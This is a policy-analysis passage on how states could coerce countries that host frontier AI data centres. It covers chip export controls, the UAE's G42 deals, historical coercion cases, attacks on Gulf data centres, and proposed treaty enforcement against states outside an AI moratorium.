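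The most direct way to coerce a host state is to restrict its supply of advanced chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of them, and most come from the American company Nvidia. No rival yet matches Nvidia's newest chips for training, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), and the alternatives from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approval. The United States can therefore stop a project before it starts by refusing an export license. It has much less influence over chips a country has already bought, because they keep working without a license.

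A supplier can cut off cloud services and models more quickly. In June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most capable models, which briefly took them offline worldwide. In *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, Balents (2026) writes that European officials took this as a warning about who controls the AI they depend on, and that some customers reportedly switched to open Chinese models. The order gave other countries a reason to depend less on American suppliers, but money alone is not enough to achieve that. Canada committed $2 billion to its own AI infrastructure, but Just Security points out that American cloud providers, which are subject to American law, still run key facilities.

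Financial pressure works best against a poor state. A coercer could bar a haven's banks from dollar payments or persuade investors to stay away. The Gulf states have some financial leverage of their own, because MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that if American AI came to depend on facilities abroad, the host states could use that dependence against the United States in a dispute.

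Finally, a protector can threaten to withdraw its protection. This would alarm a state such as the UAE, which has hostile neighbors and hosts American troops. But if the protector withdrew, it would lose bases and make its other allies doubt its promises, so it is unlikely to make this threat over a minor complaint.

The table gives a rough judgment of how strong each lever would be in American hands.

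| Lever | France | UAE | A new haven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Strong for new purchases | Strong for new purchases | Very strong, because it starts with none |
| Cloud and models | Moderate, because Mistral offers a substitute | Strong | Weak, because developers bring their own models |
| Finance | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Protection | Weak | Strong but costly to use | None, unless the United States is its patron |

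All of these levers depend on the host's alternatives. Under the earlier condition, the host complies only if C < (p − q) × D. Suppose a host would lose 30 by giving up Chinese suppliers (C), and American chips are worth 100 more to it than the next best ones (D). With p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, complying avoids an expected loss of 70, which is more than 30, so the host complies. If Chinese chips improve until the American ones are worth only 40 more, complying avoids an expected loss of only 28, and the host does better to refuse.

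### G42 and the Gulf agreements

The UAE firm G42 is an example of how these levers work. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. It had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and American officials feared that advanced technology sold to G42 would end up in China. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The next month the chairman of a congressional committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42. In February 2024 G42 said it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and in April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it, under security commitments that the American and UAE governments supported.

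G42 changed suppliers because it wanted American chips more than Chinese ones and could not have both. Nobody threatened to attack the UAE. This fits the pattern in Sudan and Pakistan, where dependence on the United States mattered when the rulers wanted something it could withhold. The change had limits, as June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, notes that two of Abu Dhabi's state funds, ADIA and Mubadala, still invest in China.

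President Trump announced much larger deals when he visited the Gulf in May 2025. G42 would lead a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi, one of the biggest outside the United States. In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, as Reuters reported in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Saudi Arabia made a similar agreement for its state-backed company, Humain. Washington later approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each company.

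The two countries' positions have since diverged. In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a group of countries normally reserved for close allies. According to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, the official reasons were the UAE's defense partnership with the United States and its support for American interests, including the war against Iran. Saudi Arabia still has only a license, which Washington can revoke for a particular product or user.

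Even with the UAE's new status, the United States can still restrict its access to chips. The rule exempts Emirati government agencies, eight American companies and, for 270 days, G42 and its subsidiary Core42. The two Emirati companies must then become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. The deadline is 6 April 2027, and the rule doesn't explain how a company would become American. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* adds that other private Emirati firms must ask Washington to approve them by name, through a process that Washington has not yet defined. An American export control officer in the UAE also works with the local authorities to stop chips from being diverted, which gives Washington some means of checking whether the UAE complies.

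The first chips have arrived, and the campus's first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said in May that his country was "all in on American tech" and "not hedging", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), though he was speaking at an American conference and had good reason to sound committed. But the UAE also has a February 2025 agreement with France, under which France is to host a one-gigawatt data center for the UAE and each country may keep government data on protected servers in the other.

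The reported conditions of the American deals concern who may have the chips and whether China could get them, but they don't limit how capable a model OpenAI or anyone else may train in Abu Dhabi. The United States has the most leverage over the UAE but the least reason to use it against these projects, because American companies will benefit from them. China has more reason to want the projects stopped. It buys a great deal of Gulf oil, but it can't cut off the chips because it doesn't supply them.

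### How this pressure differs from a threat of war

A threat to withhold chips is credible because carrying it out would cost the coercer mainly sales revenue and, like withholding aid, would be unlikely to provoke a missile attack. The coercer can also grant access in stages, as Washington has done with the 270-day limit, and so keep rewarding compliance. Military force is harder to adjust in this way. Bush could not easily have scaled back the bombing each month as the Taliban closed their camps.

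The host keeps the right to refuse, and if it does, it loses a purchase rather than its government. It can also buy from another seller. When the United States demands that a host drop Chinese suppliers, it relies on the host preferring American ones, and a harsher demand might send the host back to China.

Export controls are also slow. They affect future deliveries, so a host that already has 35,000 advanced chips could continue a training run for months. If another government believed that the run would produce superintelligence within weeks, refusing an export license would be too late, and only sabotage, a strike or a shutdown order from the host would stop it in time. Economic pressure is therefore most useful early, before a host has the means to do what the government applying the pressure fears.

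### Adding the patron to the threat condition

A threat of force against a small host may bring its patron into the conflict. The earlier condition for a believable threat left this out. With the patron included, it becomes:

B > A + r × L + s × M

Here s is the chance that the patron retaliates and M is the loss it would cause. In the first numerical example, the benefit was 100, and attacking a host that could do little damage had an expected loss of 22.5. Suppose that host acquires a patron that could inflict a loss of M = 10,000. The threat fails if s exceeds (100 − 22.5) / 10,000, or 0.775%. The host is then almost as safe as the dangerous host in that example, which deterred the coercer if the chance of retaliation exceeded 0.8%.

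The patron can also respond without military force. If the coercer depends on the same patron for weapons, its main risk might be losing some of them. The patron might also agree with the coercer's demand, in which case s falls to zero and the host faces pressure from its own patron. A smaller host's safety therefore depends heavily on relations between its patron and the coercer.

### Israel's strike on Doha

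On 9 September 2025, Israel bombed a building in Doha, Qatar, where leaders of the Palestinian movement Hamas were discussing an American ceasefire proposal for Gaza. The strike killed five lower-ranking members of Hamas and a Qatari security officer but missed the senior leaders. Hamas had kept a political office in Doha since 2012, and Qatar says it allowed the office at Washington's request so that others could negotiate with the group.

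The next day Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu defended the strike by saying that Israel had done what the United States did when it pursued al-Qaeda in Afghanistan and killed bin Laden in Pakistan. He also cited the Security Council resolution, passed after 11 September, that forbade governments to give terrorists a haven. He told Qatar and every other state harboring terrorists to expel them or bring them to justice, and said that if they did not, Israel would. This was nearly the original harboring doctrine, applied to a small, rich state that could do Israel little military harm.

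Qatar's patron was the United States, which has its largest Middle Eastern base outside Doha, but this did not deter Israel from striking Qatar. Israel's leaders had no reason to expect an American attack, so the main risk was that Washington would withhold support in response. They evidently thought that risk acceptable, perhaps because the United States had tolerated many earlier Israeli strikes on other countries.

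The United States reacted more strongly to the attack than Israel seems to have expected. Trump said he was very unhappy about it. On 29 September, during a visit to the White House, Netanyahu telephoned Qatar's prime minister, apologized for the officer's death and the violation of Qatari sovereignty, and promised not to repeat the attack. The same day, Trump signed an executive order committing the United States to treat any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to American peace and security, and to respond, possibly with military force. Critical infrastructure would presumably include a large data center.

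The Israeli strike failed to coerce Qatar, which did not expel Hamas and kept mediating until a ceasefire began in October. Some argue that the attack frightened Qatar into pressing Hamas harder, but it also made Trump press Israel harder, and the two effects are difficult to separate. The clearest result for later coercers is that US protection of Qatar became stronger. However, the US guarantee rests on an executive order, which a president can revoke, and the Senate never approved it as a treaty.

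### Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia

In July 1914 Austria-Hungary coerced Serbia even though Serbia had a great-power patron, Russia. On 28 June Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, had shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Members of a secret society in the Serbian army had armed the assassins and helped them cross the border. The society's leader also headed Serbian military intelligence, but historians still dispute how much the Serbian government knew.

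On 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept ten demands. Serbia was to suppress hostile publications and societies, dismiss officers whom Vienna would name, and let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in the investigation on Serbian soil. Serbia accepted most of the demands, some with reservations, but said that letting foreign officials join a criminal inquiry would violate its constitution. Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July.

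Serbia was weak, but its patron, Russia, was strong, and Austria-Hungary's leaders knew that Russia might fight. They proceeded partly because their own patron, Germany, had promised its support on 5 and 6 July. Both governments hoped that this would keep Russia out, so their estimate of s may have been low. Many Austro-Hungarian leaders also thought that the empire would not survive if it left Serbia unpunished, which made B very large. Russia mobilized, Germany declared war on Russia and then on France, and within a week of the attack on Serbia most of Europe's great powers were fighting.

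The case is less useful as a test of whether threats work, because most of Austria-Hungary's ministers probably wanted a war more than compliance. At a meeting on 7 July, they had agreed to make demands so severe that Serbia would almost certainly refuse them. But the case does show that choosing a small host does not by itself remove the danger of great-power retaliation. Two patrons can turn a dispute over a few conspirators into a general war, and each may act because it doubts that the other will.

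### The attacks on data centers in the Gulf

The same question arose for AI infrastructure in 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon's cloud computing company, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Two were in the UAE and one was in Bahrain. Brookings reports structural damage, power cuts, and water damage from the fire suppression systems. Balents calls the strikes the first deliberate physical attacks on private data centers in military history.

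Some of the harm was lasting. In September AWS said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its UAE zones, and its regional services were still disrupted. A company like AWS can usually move work from a damaged site to another country. Jesse Marks, a consultant, told EnterpriseAM that this is much harder for a government that runs public services or banking on its own machines.

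Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had struck the Bahrain site because the site helped provide intelligence to the American military. It then published a list of dozens of other facilities run by American companies, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus. Iran was attacking its enemy's property on the territory of the enemy's partners, not trying to stop anyone from training a dangerous model. The attacks show that data centers are easy to hit, but they did not apply the harboring doctrine to AI firms.

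The United States had not deterred Iran from attacking states under American protection, which is unsurprising because American aircraft were already bombing Iran. A patron already punishing the attacker has less left to threaten, so s × M may add little to what the attacker risks by striking again. A patron's protection is probably most useful before the patron itself goes to war. After that, hosting its troops or companies can make a small state a target.

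The hosts also stayed close to the United States after the attacks. According to Reuters, the UAE is now likely to spread most of its campus across several sites instead of one, and it is considering air defenses, underground halls and rooms inside mountains for the most sensitive data. The first gigawatt is still going ahead near an air base that American troops use. Four months after the attacks, Washington eased its chip controls, partly in return for Emirati support in the war. Brookings expects that concentrating a large amount of American AI infrastructure abroad could lead to new American commitments to defend it.

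All of this makes it harder for a government to carry out a threat if it later wants to stop a project in the Gulf. Scattered and buried data centers would take more strikes to destroy, and damage to American companies' property would give Washington another reason to respond.

### Enforcing limits on states outside an agreement

Some writers have proposed using force against smaller hosts for the sake of AI safety. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in TIME magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI development that would cover everyone, including governments and armed forces. According to MIRI's essay on MAIM, he wrote that if a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium, member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The threat was meant to prevent one country from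 defeating the moratorium by refusing to join.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four of the institute's researchers, turns the idea into a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the paper's estimate for DeepSeek's R1. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Washington approved 35,000 chips for G42, more than 2,000 times that number, and each is more powerful than an H100.

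They think the coalition must reach every country because a partial halt would not last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. Enforcement against smaller hosts is thus meant to protect a halt that the two largest hosts have already accepted.

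The coalition would begin with export controls on chips and the machines that make them. States would have a reason to join because members could keep using AI chips under supervision. Article XII would allow what the draft calls Protective Actions against states that still pursued superintelligence, ranging from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members would first have to try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. An attacker would have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to change the regime or take territory.

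These limits make Article XII narrower than the harboring doctrine, which the United States used to remove the Taliban. Scher and colleagues want to disable hardware, by force if necessary, and care less about whether the host knowingly sheltered anyone. Like the harboring doctrine, their proposal relies on the right of self-defense. They argue that superintelligence would develop so fast that states may have to act before any attack occurs.

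If both leading AI powers joined the coalition, the states most likely to protect a small host would be the ones threatening it, so s could fall close to zero. B would be enormous for any government that took the danger seriously. A host without nuclear weapons could then expect the coalition to carry out its threat. France could still retaliate, and Russia, which also has nuclear weapons, might refuse to join or might protect another state that refused. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all countries, but they admit that neither government is now worried enough to sign.

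### Whether the projects would move, and whether it would matter

One objection is that pressure on one host would only drive AI projects to another, as it did with bin Laden and the fentanyl trade. An AI company could move its researchers and copy its model weights to a friendlier country within days. Brookings notes that training depends less on location than everyday use of a model does, because no user is waiting for an instant answer. A developer can therefore train wherever it finds chips and power.

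The chips are harder to move. Abu Dhabi's campus needs gigawatts of electricity, and its first phase alone costs about $30 billion. If the coercer controls the chip supply, a company that leaves one host also needs the coercer's permission to buy chips for the next. Chip controls are therefore less vulnerable to displacement than threats aimed at a single government.

This advantage may not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 3.7 × 10²² in three years. Eventually a haven could train such a model on untracked chips. Their draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, which they concede is controversial.

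A more basic objection is that threatening smaller hosts leaves the most capable developers alone. If the danger comes from frontier AI, closing every data center outside the United States and China would leave the leading companies in both countries in place, and might even strengthen them by eliminating competitors. The draft treaty avoids this problem by restraining the two leading countries first, which a doctrine used only against small states would not do.

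Pressure on small hosts alone could still reduce some other dangers. A developer well behind the frontier could release a model that helps terrorists design a weapon, and a company that wanted to avoid safety testing would have reason to base itself in a haven. Stopping such a developer would be worthwhile even if American and Chinese companies continued as before, but only if it was doing something harmful that others were not. Banning its model would not prevent harm if everyone could already download a similar one from China.

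### The "unwilling or unable" test

A rule that great powers enforce only on weaker states may also lack legitimacy, an issue international lawyers have debated in connection with terrorism. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense against an armed attack. Under the "unwilling or unable" test, a state attacked by a private group may use force against that group in another country without the host's consent if the host won't or can't deal with the threat.

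Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, traces the test to the law of neutrality, which let a state at war act against enemy forces on neutral territory if the neutral state failed to stop them. Supporters extend that reasoning to private groups in peacetime. To judge whether a host is able to stop a group, lawyers look at the host's resources, its past response to the group and its efforts to prevent attacks. The state that wants to use force makes this judgment itself, and no outside body has to confirm it.

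Governments disagree about whether the test is law. The United States, Britain, Germany, Canada, Australia, Turkey and Israel are among those that have explicitly relied on it. Syria, Cuba, Venezuela and Ecuador objected when American forces bombed the Islamic State group in Syria. States seem more willing to accept the test when they are the ones applying it. Russia used similar language in 2002 to threaten Chechen rebels in Georgia, but in 2014 it said that strikes in Syria needed the Syrian government's consent or the Security Council's approval.

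Terranova (2023) expects AI to make the test's effects more unequal. Armed groups can buy drones and software cheaply, while radar, interceptors and trained staff are expensive. The least-developed countries will often be unable to stop an AI-assisted attack from their territory, even when they are willing. The victim state might be no better able to stop the attack, but the test doesn't require it to be. Terranova therefore proposes dropping "unable" from the test, so that a victim could use force only if the host refused both to act and to accept reasonable help.

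Terranova's proposal would apply to a state that deliberately shelters a reckless developer, because such a state counts as unwilling. It would protect a poor country where criminals had used rented servers without the government's knowledge, as long as the country let foreign engineers in. The victim state would still decide what help is reasonable. Even the existing test would not clearly permit a strike on a data center before its models had harmed anyone, because a training run is not an armed attack. Terranova concentrates on physical attacks and notes that few, if any, known cyberattacks seem serious enough to count as armed attacks.

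Becker Lorca (2013), in *Rules for the "Global War on Terror"*, attributes the inequality to who writes the rules. He argues that the expansive view of self-defense reflects the position of powerful Western states and gives too little weight to other states' interest in avoiding foreign intervention. He also rejects the restrictive view, under which nearly all such force is unlawful, because it gives that interest too much weight. He distinguishes between states that harbor a group, innocent states, and what he calls "cohabitant" states, and he wants conditions that would limit intervention without ruling it out. A small state might accept such a rule if it had some say in the conditions.

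Unequal rules can also win wide support. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest, yet almost every state has joined it. In return, the other members got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate disarmament. Scher and colleagues propose a similar exchange, in which states that accept inspections get access to supervised chips, but they also ask the two strongest states to stop.

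Article XII of the draft agreement applies to members and outsiders alike, so it would even permit a strike on an American or Chinese data center. But the draft's procedures favor the United States and China. Inspecting a suspected site would require the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are those two countries, so either could block an inspection of its own sites, although each would also run its own intelligence effort against the other. The same council would judge whether an attack had been justified. A state outside the agreement would have no vote and would never have accepted the clause under which members promise not to treat such attacks as aggression. Its government would have good reason to see the arrangement as two great powers policing everyone else, and to look for a patron before they acted against it.
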